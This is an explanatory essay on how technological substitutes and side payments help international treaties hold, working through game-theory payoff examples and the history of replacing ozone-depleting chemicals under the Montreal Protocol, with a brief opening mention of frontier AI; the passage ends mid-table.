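# How Technological Substitutes and Side Payments Make International Restraint Easier, and Whether They Could for AI

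## Why some international problems are harder to solve than others

Governments have used technological substitutes and side payments to make international restraint easier to agree on and easier to keep. Restraint means not doing, or doing less of, the thing an agreement limits, such as catching fish, burning coal or making a certain chemical. A substitute is a technology that provides the same service as the restricted one without the harm. A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for its restraint. The best-known case is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in which both played a part and some companies came to favour the restriction. It is a newer question whether similar measures could support restraint in frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time.

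Political scientists use "regime" to mean the rules, bodies and procedures by which states manage a shared problem, usually with a treaty at the centre. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, include unwritten norms and informal cooperation as well as legal texts. Some of these treaties never enter into force, some stay unchanged, and others expand to cover matters that nobody had in mind at the start.

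### Agreements without an enforcer

A contract between two companies holds partly because a court can enforce it, but no court has that power over states. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that taking part in a treaty is voluntary. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify one, and a state that ratifies a treaty and then breaks it may face no effective enforcement. A state can also leave lawfully after giving notice. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a state to honour its obligations but cannot compel it to. A treaty that requires real sacrifice therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that no party gains by leaving or breaking it.

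States can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing up a shared resource. Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding waters to four miles in 1930, twelve in 1958, fifty in 1972 and two hundred in 1975. Once other states accepted the claim, Iceland could keep foreign boats out and manage its fish stock better. Barrett judges that wider territorial waters and 200-mile economic zones have effectively nationalised most of the world's commercial fisheries. But division doesn't work for fish that spread evenly through a shared sea, or for the atmosphere, so there states depend on one another's restraint.

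### A ten-country example

Suppose ten identical countries share a problem. When one country restrains itself, every country, including that one, gains b = 1. The country that restrains itself also loses c = 4, and no other country shares that loss. Each country's outcome depends on its own choice and on how many of the other nine restrain themselves.

| Other countries holding back | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from carrying on |
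|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 |

A country that holds back alone loses 3. If all ten hold back, each gains 6. A country that carries on while the other nine hold back gets 9. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without giving anything up oneself. In every row, a country gets 3 more by carrying on than by holding back. If all ten governments follow their own interests, they will therefore all carry on and each end up with 0, when each could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent.

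Restraint pays for the country itself when b is at least as large as c. It pays for the group when the benefit to all N countries together, N × b, exceeds c. The difficult cases lie in between:

b < c < N × b, or in the example, 1 < c < 10.

When c is between 1 and 10, the problem is malign, meaning that each country gains by not doing its part, though all would be better off if everyone did. When c is 1 or less, the problem is benign, because restraint is in each country's own interest. When c is above 10, restraint costs more than it is worth even to the whole group, so countries have no reason to want an agreement.

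Some problems also become benign only after enough countries have acted. Suppose acting costs a country 4 if it acts alone but 0.5 once five others have acted, perhaps because the equipment gets cheaper as more countries buy it. No country wants to go first, but all the remaining countries want to join once five have acted. This is a coordination game, and governments can solve it by assuring each other that they will act together. Some scholars hold that most international problems are of this kind and that free riding is therefore a minor worry. Barrett accepts that many are, but he is concerned with the others, where assurance is not enough because a country that is certain the other nine will hold back still does better by carrying on.

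Countries that deal with each other year after year can threaten to punish a cheat, but the threat may not be credible. Suppose the ten agree that if one leaves, the other nine will abandon restraint too, so that the leaver drops from 6 to 0 instead of rising to 9. If the nine keep up their restraint, they still get 9 − 4 = 5 each, and they would lose all of it by carrying out the threat. They would rather renegotiate, and the country thinking of leaving knows this. Barrett makes the same objection to the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome. These theorems leave out renegotiation, and real governments renegotiate often. When three or more governments can renegotiate, it may be impossible to devise a self-enforcing treaty with full cooperation.

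A smaller agreement can still hold. If five of the ten countries restrain themselves, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. If one left, the remaining four would get 4 − 4 = 0 from continuing, so they would lose nothing by stopping. Their threat to stop is now believable, and nobody gains by leaving. An agreement among six would not hold, because if one left, the other five would still get 1 each and continue to restrain themselves, so a country could gain by leaving. With five members, the five countries outside the agreement get 5 each without restraining themselves.

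If the benefit doubles to b = 2, universal restraint is worth 16 to each country instead of 6, but the group that can hold itself together shrinks from five countries to three, because the members have more to lose by carrying out their threat. This fits what Barrett calls a depressing result, that cooperation is often harder to achieve where the gains from it are largest. Deterring free riding in those cases requires harsh penalties, which usually hurt the countries that impose them.

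### Where malignancy comes from

The vocabulary comes from the political scientist Arild Underdal (1987), who asked in *International Cooperation* why states so often fail to cooperate even when the case for it looks convincing. He distinguished two broad mechanisms. The first, incongruity, occurs when the choice that is best for a state differs from the one that is best for the group. It can arise from externalities, meaning effects on others, or from competition. The second, which he called cost-efficiency, covers states that have compatible interests but fail to pool their efforts or match their choices. Underdal considered incongruity the more malign of the two, especially when it arises from competition. The ten-country example includes only externalities. A government that also counts the competitive advantage it gains by going ahead while rivals hold back has more than 3 to gain from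 carrying on.

*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to fourteen regimes. Its scheme has three sources of malignancy, according to Ronald Mitchell's *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006): the incentives of the underlying game, asymmetries and cleavages.

The incentives are malign when each state's own costs and benefits differ from the group's, which in the example is the gap between b and N × b. Asymmetry means that states want different things from an agreement, as when an upstream country pollutes a river and a downstream country drinks from it. In the example, suppose one of the ten values each act of restraint at only 0.2. Universal restraint would leave it with 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2, worse off than with no agreement, while the other nine still get 6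 each. Such a state is a laggard, meaning one that holds back because it gains little from the agreement or finds it costly. Cleavages are cumulative when the same states lose on issue after issue, which leaves little room to offset a loss on one with a win on another.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, went back to the data of the 2002 study, which yielded 37 usable cases once the researchers had split the regimes into components and phases. Coders had rated each problem from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), according to how the parties themselves saw it. In the original study, the odds that states would improve their behaviour significantly were nineteen to one (about a 95 percent chance) when a capable regime dealt with a non-malign problem that was fairly well understood, and one to eight (about 11 percent)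 when a weak regime dealt with a malign problem under high uncertainty.

The comparison changes three things at once, though, and malignancy is not decisive by itself. With the other factors controlled for one at a time, its correlation with improved behaviour averaged only −0.11, against −0.36 for uncertainty about the problem. In a second, larger database of 23 regimes, malignancy had stronger correlations of around −0.3. The combination of malignancy and uncertainty did the most damage in the 2002 data, and Breitmeier and colleagues describe it as "lethal" for problem solving.

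The ten-country example suggests one reason. If governments suspect that b is 0.3, the benefit to the whole group is 3, which is less than the cost of 4, so restraint doesn't seem worthwhile even for all ten together. A government that would rather not act has good reason to take the low estimate seriously. The correlations are tentative because they rest on few cases and on expert judgments, and a coder who knows that a negotiation failed may be more likely to call the problem malign. Still, they are evidence against treating malign problems as hopeless. The 2002 study also found that regimes did better than its own model of collective action predicted.

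### What can change

If malign problems sometimes yield, the inequality indicates where to look for the reason. A government will hold back of its own accord when

b + t + p ≥ c,

where t is any side payment it receives and p is the weight it gives to the profits of companies that gain from the restriction. With b = 1 and c = 4, restraint falls short by 3.

A substitute lowers c, the cost of restraint. If a new technology cuts that cost from 4 to 0.5, the problem stops being malign for all ten countries and no enforcement is needed. Universal restraint also becomes more valuable, worth 9.5 to each country instead of 6. A side payment leaves the cost unchanged but compensates a particular state. The money has to come out of other countries' gains, and each of them would rather the others paid. Coalitions of companies affect what governments see as their interest. A ministry that hears only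 from the makers of a restricted product will see a high cost, while one that also hears from the makers of its replacement may see an opportunity, even if the cost to the country as a whole is the same.

This reasoning assumes that payoffs can change and that agreements help change them. A less flattering explanation of successful treaties is that governments sign them when the payoffs are already favourable. Barrett calls the record of compliance with international agreements exemplary, but that is little evidence against this explanation. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep shallow promises because these require little change, and accept deep ones but later break them. Mitchell and colleagues agree that high compliance need not mean high effectiveness, but they point to many documented cases in which states did less environmental harm than they would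 have without the institution.

Comparing strict treaties with lax ones does not resolve the matter either, because the difficulty of a problem affects how strict its treaty is. Mitchell observes that states may ban a harmful activity when affordable alternatives exist, but only restrain its growth when they do not. The strictest treaties could therefore be the most successful simply because they address the easiest problems.

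A fairer test sets what happened under a regime against what would have happened without it. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe a measure, due to Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, that also brings in the best outcome the states could have reached together:

effectiveness = (actual − no regime) / (best possible − no regime).

In the original example, the ten countries get a total of 0 without a regime and 60 if all hold back. The five-country agreement gives them 30, so it scores 0.5. If the cost of restraint is 0.5 from the start, all ten countries hold back with or without a treaty. The denominator is then zero, and a treaty cannot improve the outcome even though every country would comply with it.

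The hard part is knowing what would have happened without the regime, because two different histories can leave the same record. In one, a company finds a cheap substitute for its own reasons, and governments then ban a product they no longer need. In the other, governments agree on a limit while restraint is still expensive, and companies look for a substitute because the limit has created a market for it. Both end with ten countries holding back at a cost of 0.5, but the agreement changed the payoffs only in the second. For any agreement that appears to have worked, the question is therefore whether the payoffs were already favourable when governments made it or became favourable because of it.

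## How a cheaper substitute changes the incentive to break an agreement

Suppose each of the ten countries in the earlier example can switch to a substitute at an extra cost of 4, whatever the others do. Each switch is still worth 1 to every country, so the payoffs are the same as before.

Economists use two tests to predict how many countries would keep a treaty to switch to a substitute. The group of countries that have signed, called a coalition, is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. The tests assume that when a member leaves, the remaining members do whatever is best for them as a group.

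A coalition of four passes both tests. Each member gets 4 − 4 = 0. If one leaves, the other three would get 3 − 4 = −1 by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver still gets 0. An outsider gets 4 without paying anything and would get only 5 − 4 = 1 by joining. A coalition of five fails, because a member that left would go from 1 to 4 while the other four, who still break even, kept using the substitute. (The five-country agreement described earlier holds only if four countries that merely break even would rather stop.)

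The four members gain nothing from their treaty. The six outsiders get 4 each, so the total is 24, when universal switching would give 60. The same calculation for other costs gives these results:

| Cost of switching | Countries that switch | Gain per switcher | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all ten switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
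| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 17.8 | 89 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | none left | 90 | 90 |

A cheaper substitute does little good until its cost falls to 1. Halving the cost from 4 to 2 lowers the total gain, because two countries are now enough to break even and the other eight can benefit without switching. At a cost of 1.1, the total gain is only 17.8. At 1, each country's own benefit covers its cost, so all ten switch without a treaty and the total gain rises to 90.

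Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, found a similar pattern in simulations with a hundred countries and a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air. When removing a unit costs 79.5 times what it is worth to one country, eighty countries sign and the world gains 16,400. When it costs 19.5 times that value, twenty sign and the world gains 16,100, even though full cooperation would now gain about four times as much as before. High membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has achieved much. The nine-country treaty in the table includes nearly every country because there is so little to gain.

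### Technologies that get cheaper as others adopt them

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, Barrett (2006) asked whether governments would do better to negotiate over new technology than over emission cuts. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, describes Barrett's scheme as two agreements, one to pay for research into a technology that could eliminate emissions and another to adopt that technology.

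Countries might well pay for the research, since a country that withholds its share loses the whole benefit if the project needs a fixed sum and every contribution is essential. But once the technology exists, adopting it still costs each country more than its own benefit, so each has the incentive described above to break the adoption treaty. Barrett concluded that a technology treaty generally does no better than a treaty to cut emissions.

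The exception was technology with increasing returns, which becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) gives shipping as one example. Running ships on ammonia means changing engines, ships and ports, and a shipowner has little use for an ammonia engine if few ports sell the fuel.

Suppose the cost of switching falls by 0.3 for each other country that has switched. The table compares a technology that would cost 4 for a country switching alone with one whose cost research has already cut to 3. A country's own gain is the benefit of 1 it gets from its own switch, minus the cost.

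| Other countries that have switched | Cost, starting from 4 | Own gain | Cost, starting from 3 | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 7 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the cost starts at 4, it is still 1.3 after the other nine countries have switched, so the last country does better by staying out. Increasing returns would have to lower the cost further for that country to gain by switching.

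If the substitute's extra cost starts at 3, the tipping point is seven countries. A country prefers to switch once at least seven others have, and to wait until then. If all ten switch, each gets 10 − 0.3 = 9.7, and a country that went back to the old technology would get only 9. No country gains by leaving, so the agreement needs no punishments. Barrett argues that research can be worth funding just because it may turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

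Getting seven countries to switch is difficult. A country that switches alone loses 2, so a world in which nobody switches is also stable. Moving early can be expensive. Barrett cites an estimate that promoting electric vehicles costs Norway about €1,370 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoids. The old technology may have increasing returns too, which would make the first switches even harder.

A treaty can remove most of this risk by obliging its members to switch only when enough countries have joined. Suppose the threshold is seven out of ten countries. If only six join, nobody has to switch, so nobody loses. Once a seventh joins, the members switch and the other three follow in their own interest. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) uses the term "tipping set" for a group whose move brings everyone else along, and argues that climate negotiations have one.

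People don't always choose the agreement that is easier to keep. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, ran an experiment in which groups chose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game. The prisoner's dilemma offered the best possible outcome, but nobody had an incentive to stick to it. Many groups kept choosing it anyway, and the groups that eventually moved to the tipping game did better. Negotiators could make the same mistake by holding out for an ideal emissions target instead of accepting a less ambitious technology standard that countries would keep.

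### Research that lowers the cost for everyone

Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, objected that Barrett's model treats the cost of adoption as fixed. In their model, the cost, c(M), depends on M, the total that all countries spend on research, and every country can use the results. Adoption then doesn't require increasing returns, because if research lowers the cost to a single country's own benefit, each country adopts the technology out of self-interest.

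Suppose that in the ten-country example

c(M) = 4 · exp(−M/8).

The cost starts at 4 and halves with every 5.5 or so of research spending. It reaches 1 when M = 8 · ln 4, or about 11.1. If the ten countries split the bill equally, each pays 1.11 for research and 1 to adopt the technology, and gets 10 from the ten adoptions:

10 − 1 − 1.11 = 7.89.

No country gains by changing its contribution. If one withholds its 1.11, total spending falls to just under 10, the adoption cost stays at about 1.15 and nobody adopts, so the country saves 1.11 but loses 9. If it pays an extra 1 instead, its own adoption cost falls by only about 0.12.

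The ten countries together do best by minimising 10 · c(M) + M, which means spending about 12.9. This lowers the cost to 0.8 and leaves each country with 7.91. Countries acting separately can therefore come within 0.02 of the best possible result, whereas they fell far short of it when the cost was fixed at 4.

However, spending nothing on research is also an equilibrium. If nobody else contributes, a country would have to spend 11.1 by itself to gain 9. The obstacle has moved from adopting the technology to coordinating on research funding. If the necessary research cost less than 9, one country would fund it alone. If it cost more than 90, it would not be worthwhile even for all ten countries together. Barrett identifies the same middle range in *Getting to Zero*, where research is worthwhile only if countries share the cost.

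Assurance may not settle who pays. Two of the ten countries could fund the research at 5.55 each and come out 3.45 ahead, while the other eight paid nothing and gained 9 each. This arrangement is stable too, because either funder would lose its gain by withdrawing, but every government would rather be among the eight. Hoel and de Zeeuw exclude such unequal outcomes by assumption. Real negotiators can't exclude them, and a government that expects others to fund the research has a reason to hold out.

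In this example, a treaty among all ten countries would be stable but would add only 0.02 per country. A treaty could add more in Hoel and de Zeeuw's own example, which has twenty countries and a cost of 225/M, where M is research spending. Bringing the cost down to 1 takes spending of 225, but the best level for the group is only 67. Countries acting separately therefore spend far too much on research and end up with 7.75 each, when they could get 13.29.

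A coalition of sixteen is stable in that case. It spends 60 on research and accepts an adoption cost of 3.75. Its members get 8.5 each and the four outsiders get 16 each, for an average of 10. But each member now pays 3.75 to adopt and gets a benefit of 1 from its own adoption, so it would gain by backing out once the research was done. The result assumes that members can't back out, which is a strong assumption for a treaty without an enforcer.

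Results from other models are mixed. Rubio finds that full participation can be stable, with large gains, when the damage from emissions is high and outsiders get little use out of the members' research. That reverses the usual result that cooperation fails where it matters most, but it depends on treaty members having better access to the technology than outsiders. According to Rubio's survey of the field, Carsten Helm and Klaus Schmidt find that when countries invest in research on their own before negotiating emission cuts, the early investment makes free riding more attractive. Simulation studies of technology agreements also have conflicting results.

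### Spending more or less on technology than is efficient

In the models so far, countries decide once. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) considers countries that invest in green technology and then choose their emissions in each of infinitely many periods.

In the original example, universal restraint is worth 6 a year to each country. A country that cheats gets 9 for one year and nothing afterwards, because the others then stop restraining themselves too. If governments are impatient and value each year's payoff at only a quarter of the previous year's, keeping the agreement is worth 6 + 1.5 + 0.375 + …, or 8 in total. Cheating is worth 9, so the agreement fails.

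Now suppose the treaty obliges each country to spend 1.8 a year on equipment that lowers the cost of restraint from 4 to 2.5. The equipment costs more than the 1.5 it saves, but it removes the incentive to cheat. Once a country has bought it, restraint brings 7.5 in the current year and 5.7 in each later year, which together are worth 9.4, while cheating still brings 9. The agreement therefore holds, and each country gets 5.7 a year instead of nothing.

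Harstad reaches this result in a more general model, where a self-enforcing treaty may have to require more green investment than would otherwise be efficient. A country that already has plenty of renewable energy gains less by burning extra fuel, so its promise not to is easier to believe. The extra investment is useful when governments are too impatient to keep the ideal agreement and when green technology is relatively expensive.

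Relatively cheap green technology can also give countries a reason to break an agreement. Suppose better equipment costs 3 a year and lowers the remaining cost of restraint to 0.5. The total of 3.5 is less than 4, so the purchase is efficient and gives each country 6.5 a year. But 3.5 is still more than the 1 a country gains from its own restraint, so each would rather leave the buying to others. If one country skips the purchase, the other nine already have their equipment and will continue, because restraint now costs them only 0.5 each. The country that skipped gets 9 that year, while keeping the agreement is worth only 8.7, so the agreement fails.

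Weaker equipment would work better here. If it costs 2.4 and restraint then costs another 1.4, each country gets only 6.2 a year. But each country would buy the equipment, because the other nine could believably threaten to abandon restraint if it didn't, since restraint would still cost each of them 1.4 for a benefit of 1. Harstad finds that in such cases the best self-enforcing treaty limits green investment, and countries may even have to punish one that invests too much.

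Technology that raises the gain from the restricted activity, such as better drilling equipment, makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose it makes continuing the activity worth 1 more each year. A government that cheats then gets 10 in the first year instead of 9, and 1 a year instead of 0 once all restraint has collapsed. The agreement now holds only if governments value next year's payoff at least four-ninths as much as this year's, up from one-third.

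Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2015), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, call this "brown" technology and give Canada's tar sands and Australia's coal mines as examples. They conclude that a treaty may have to restrict investment in such technology as well as emissions. They extend the argument to adaptation, such as sturdier infrastructure, because a country that has protected itself from the harm loses less if cooperation breaks down. They suggest this may be their most controversial finding. The likely reason is that it would mean asking countries to leave themselves more exposed to climate damage.

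Negotiators often give reluctant countries lighter duties to persuade them to join. In the model, however, small countries and those that suffer least from emissions should invest the most in clean technology because they are the most tempted to cheat. These countries still gain from the agreement in the model. A country that did not gain would be unlikely to accept the heaviest duties unless others paid for them.

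All these results depend on the threat that everyone will abandon restraint after a violation, and renegotiation weakens that threat. Harstad and colleagues find that this strengthens the case for extra green investment, because a milder punishment deters cheating only if the temptation to cheat is also smaller.

### What a substitute has to offer

The examples assume that the substitute provides the same service as the product it replaces. If it doesn't, the shortfall is part of the cost. If a substitute costs 0.6 and its poorer service costs a country another 0.7, the total cost is 1.3, which is too much for a country that gains 1.

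Wind power shows how large this difference can be. Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, reports an estimate that wind farms near Chicago could compete with natural gas if emitters paid $38 per ton of carbon dioxide. But gas plants can also run when the air is still, and storing surplus wind power as hydrogen for calm days would be competitive only at about $93 per ton. These figures are old, but they show why the price of the substitute alone can mislead.

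The full cost also must not exceed the adopter's own benefit, unless increasing returns or a believable threat make up the difference. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, lists the modest cost of replacing ozone-damaging chemicals as one of the unusually favourable conditions for the ozone treaty.

A technology that is cheap enough for most countries may still be too expensive for a laggard. Suppose one of the ten values each adoption at only 0.2. It will adopt the technology once the cost falls to 0.2, which in the research example takes total spending of about 24 instead of 11.1. Paying this country the 0.8 shortfall would cost the others far less than the additional research. Barrett notes that patents or a lack of technical expertise can also keep a country from adopting a technology.

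Finally, somebody has to fund the research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, spending 11.1 is certain to bring the cost down to 1, so each government knows that its share is essential. Real research is uncertain, so a government can more easily believe that its money won't decide the outcome. Companies won't fill the whole gap, because patents do not reward the most basic research. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, in *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, use the term double free riding for what happens when research benefits spill across borders and countries leave both the emission cuts and the research to one another.

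## Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers first used as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so industry began using them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer filters out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

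In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Developing countries could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined.

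The parties soon tightened these terms, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. By 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the treaty. How much the treaty contributed to this depends largely on what substitutes existed in 1987.

### The substitutes available in 1987

Aerosol sprays were the easiest case. In 1974, deodorants, hairsprays and similar products accounted for about half of all emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). American consumers cut their purchases by more than half after the warning about ozone damage, and companies switched to hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-on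 sticks. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. The replacements cost so much less that Mexican industry switched too.

Yet sprays still made up more than a third of weighted use worldwide in 1987, because most of Europe and many other countries had kept using CFCs in them even though a substitute was cheaper. European spray makers denied that alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

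For foam food packaging, a partial substitute called HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. It contains less chlorine than the CFC it replaced and does less damage to ozone. American regulators approved it for this use in 1988, and packaging companies agreed to give up CFCs within a year. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many other uses.

Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with the solvent CFC-113. In January 1988, four months after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based method that worked just as well. Other companies later developed a way of soldering that left nothing to clean off. The idea came partly from Brazilian engineers at a Ford factory, who had made a less corrosive soldering flux from local plants.

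CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. The most promising candidate was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and evaporates at pressures similar to those of the CFC in car air conditioners. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but nobody had produced this one commercially. Companies still had to test whether it was toxic, find lubricants that worked with it and learn to make it cheaply in bulk. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a, carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to invest. Meanwhile, garages bought equipment to recover and recycle the old refrigerant, and sales of this equipment passed $2 billion within a year.

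Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorine-based chemicals. In the remaining 85 percent, companies changed to a different technology, stopped leaks or dropped the product.

### What the substitutes cost

In 1987 a team of experts from five countries, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. But many actually sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000).

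Even at ten times the price, the chemical was often a small part of the cost of the product that contained it. If a car air conditioner holds one kilogram of refrigerant, a rise from $1.50 to $15 per kilogram adds $13.50 to the price of a new car. Converting an air conditioner that already ran on CFCs cost much more, between $200 and $800.

Some forecasts of the cost of replacing CFCs were too high and others too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared American forecasts with later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for the two most common CFCs and slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988 appear to have been too low. Analysts may have overcorrected once substitutes began to appear.

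Cost forecasts for other regulations also have a mixed record. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that they had been too high for 12 of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and too low for 6. The cost of restraint may therefore not always turn out lower than expected.

The highest forecasts came from opponents of the phase-out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. The EPA had estimated $21 billion for the whole American economy, but that estimate was for the original treaty, which only halved CFC use.

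Governments also narrowed the price gap by making CFCs more expensive. In 1990 the United States introduced a tax that started at $1.37 per pound (about $3 per kilogram) for the most common CFCs, roughly twice what the chemicals had cost in 1987. By 1995 the rate was $5.35 per pound, and substitutes that had once looked expensive were often the cheapest legal option.

### How the controls tightened as alternatives appeared

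In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up four expert panels to advise the parties on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two later merged. Tolba let engineers from industry and the armed forces join the technology panel, with preference for organisations already trying to give up the chemicals. The panel's co-chairs recruited the members themselves instead of relying on nominations. For the first assessment they excluded experts from companies that produced the chemicals.

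These engineers knew which uses were hard to replace, and many of them could change practice in their own organisations. One co-chair of the halon committee led the American committee that set standards for halon in fire protection, and the other was responsible for the US Air Force's halon phase-out. About 90 percent of halon emissions came from testing and training, so the two arranged the research and demonstrations that would let fire services stop releasing halon in exercises. Electronics experts on another committee documented that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. Because of this work, the parties agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years ahead of the other chemicals.

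An unusual voting rule let the parties act on such findings quickly. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the parties can speed up cuts to a chemical already listed by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Six months after formal notice, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. DeSombre notes that many of the most dramatic changes were made this way.

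Exemptions made strict deadlines easier to accept. Suppose a country uses 100 tons of a chemical and can cheaply replace 95, but needs the other 5 for asthma inhalers until a new propellant has passed medical trials. A ban without exceptions would have to be delayed until the propellant passed, but if the ban exempts inhalers, the country can give up the 95 tons immediately. Every user could claim to be a special case, so in 1992 the parties created a procedure for judging whether a use was essential, and they rejected a number of applications.

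Andersen and colleagues helped run these institutions, so they have reason to think well of them, but they also describe failures. The foam committee dismissed market information about one alternative and promoted fluorine-based chemicals too strongly, and the refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons. Halon production ended while stocks were still so large that airlines saw no need to find a substitute.

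### Whether the treaty caused the substitutes

DeSombre argues that, contrary to common belief, substitutes were not ready when the negotiations began. Some manufacturers had started research in the late 1970s but gave it up around 1981, when they estimated that the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Because little regulation was expected, there was no market for a more expensive product. DuPont, the largest producer, resumed its research only in 1986, when international controls had become likely.

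Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the treaty's effect by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes. Few appeared before 1987, and the numbers rose steeply afterwards. Because chemical research might have been growing in general, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 industrial pollutants that were unrelated to ozone and had followed a similar trend up to 1987. Relative to that group, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. For articles, the increase was more than 500 percent.

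This method counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 as a single group and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matched its earlier history. The estimated increases fell to about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

Monthly patent applications rose gradually after the treaty was signed, which suggests that companies hadn't already found substitutes and kept them secret until a treaty created a market. Companies with secret substitutes should have rushed to file in the first months, before their rivals did. Patenting also rose for nearly all of the substitutes that had only industrial uses, so consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase well either.

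The treaty's effects are harder to separate from those of other events of the time. In March 1988 scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone losses over Antarctica. The estimates also include the effects of the stricter amendments and the national laws that followed. The United States might have regulated CFCs even without a treaty, and DeSombre reports that stricter American rules already seemed inevitable to the industry. Companies would then have had some reason to look for substitutes, but a smaller market for them.

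Some alternatives were also available in 1987. Spray makers already had cheap replacements, HCFC-22 was in production, and users could save a good deal of CFC by recycling it and handling it more carefully. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) records a technological substitute as absent before 1989 and present afterwards, but no single date fits every use. Dugoua more accurately describes the first large share of the cuts as cheap and the rest as steadily more expensive and uncertain. That would explain why governments agreed to only a 50 percent cut in 1987 and waited until 1990 to agree on a full phase-out.

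Dugoua argues that the modest early cuts made the later ones affordable. In the ten-country example, suppose the chemical has three uses, and each time a country ends one of them, every country gains 1. Replacing the chemical costs a country 0.5 in sprays, 1.2 in solvents and 4 in refrigerators. Countries acting on their own will replace it only in sprays.

A treaty that also covers solvents requires each country to spend 1.2 for a benefit to itself of 1. A country would gain only 0.2 by leaving, so even a mild penalty, such as a trade restriction, can keep it in. If the treaty leads to research that lowers the cost of replacing the chemical in refrigerators from 4 to 0.9, every country will replace it there too. But this works only if the first treaty goes at least slightly beyond what countries would have done anyway. A treaty limited to sprays would have given companies no new reason to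 do research.

### Whether the problem was already easy

Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, denies that the ozone problem was a prisoner's dilemma. His argument rests mainly on EPA estimates from the time. They appear below in billions of 1985 dollars, alongside the EPA's projections of ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
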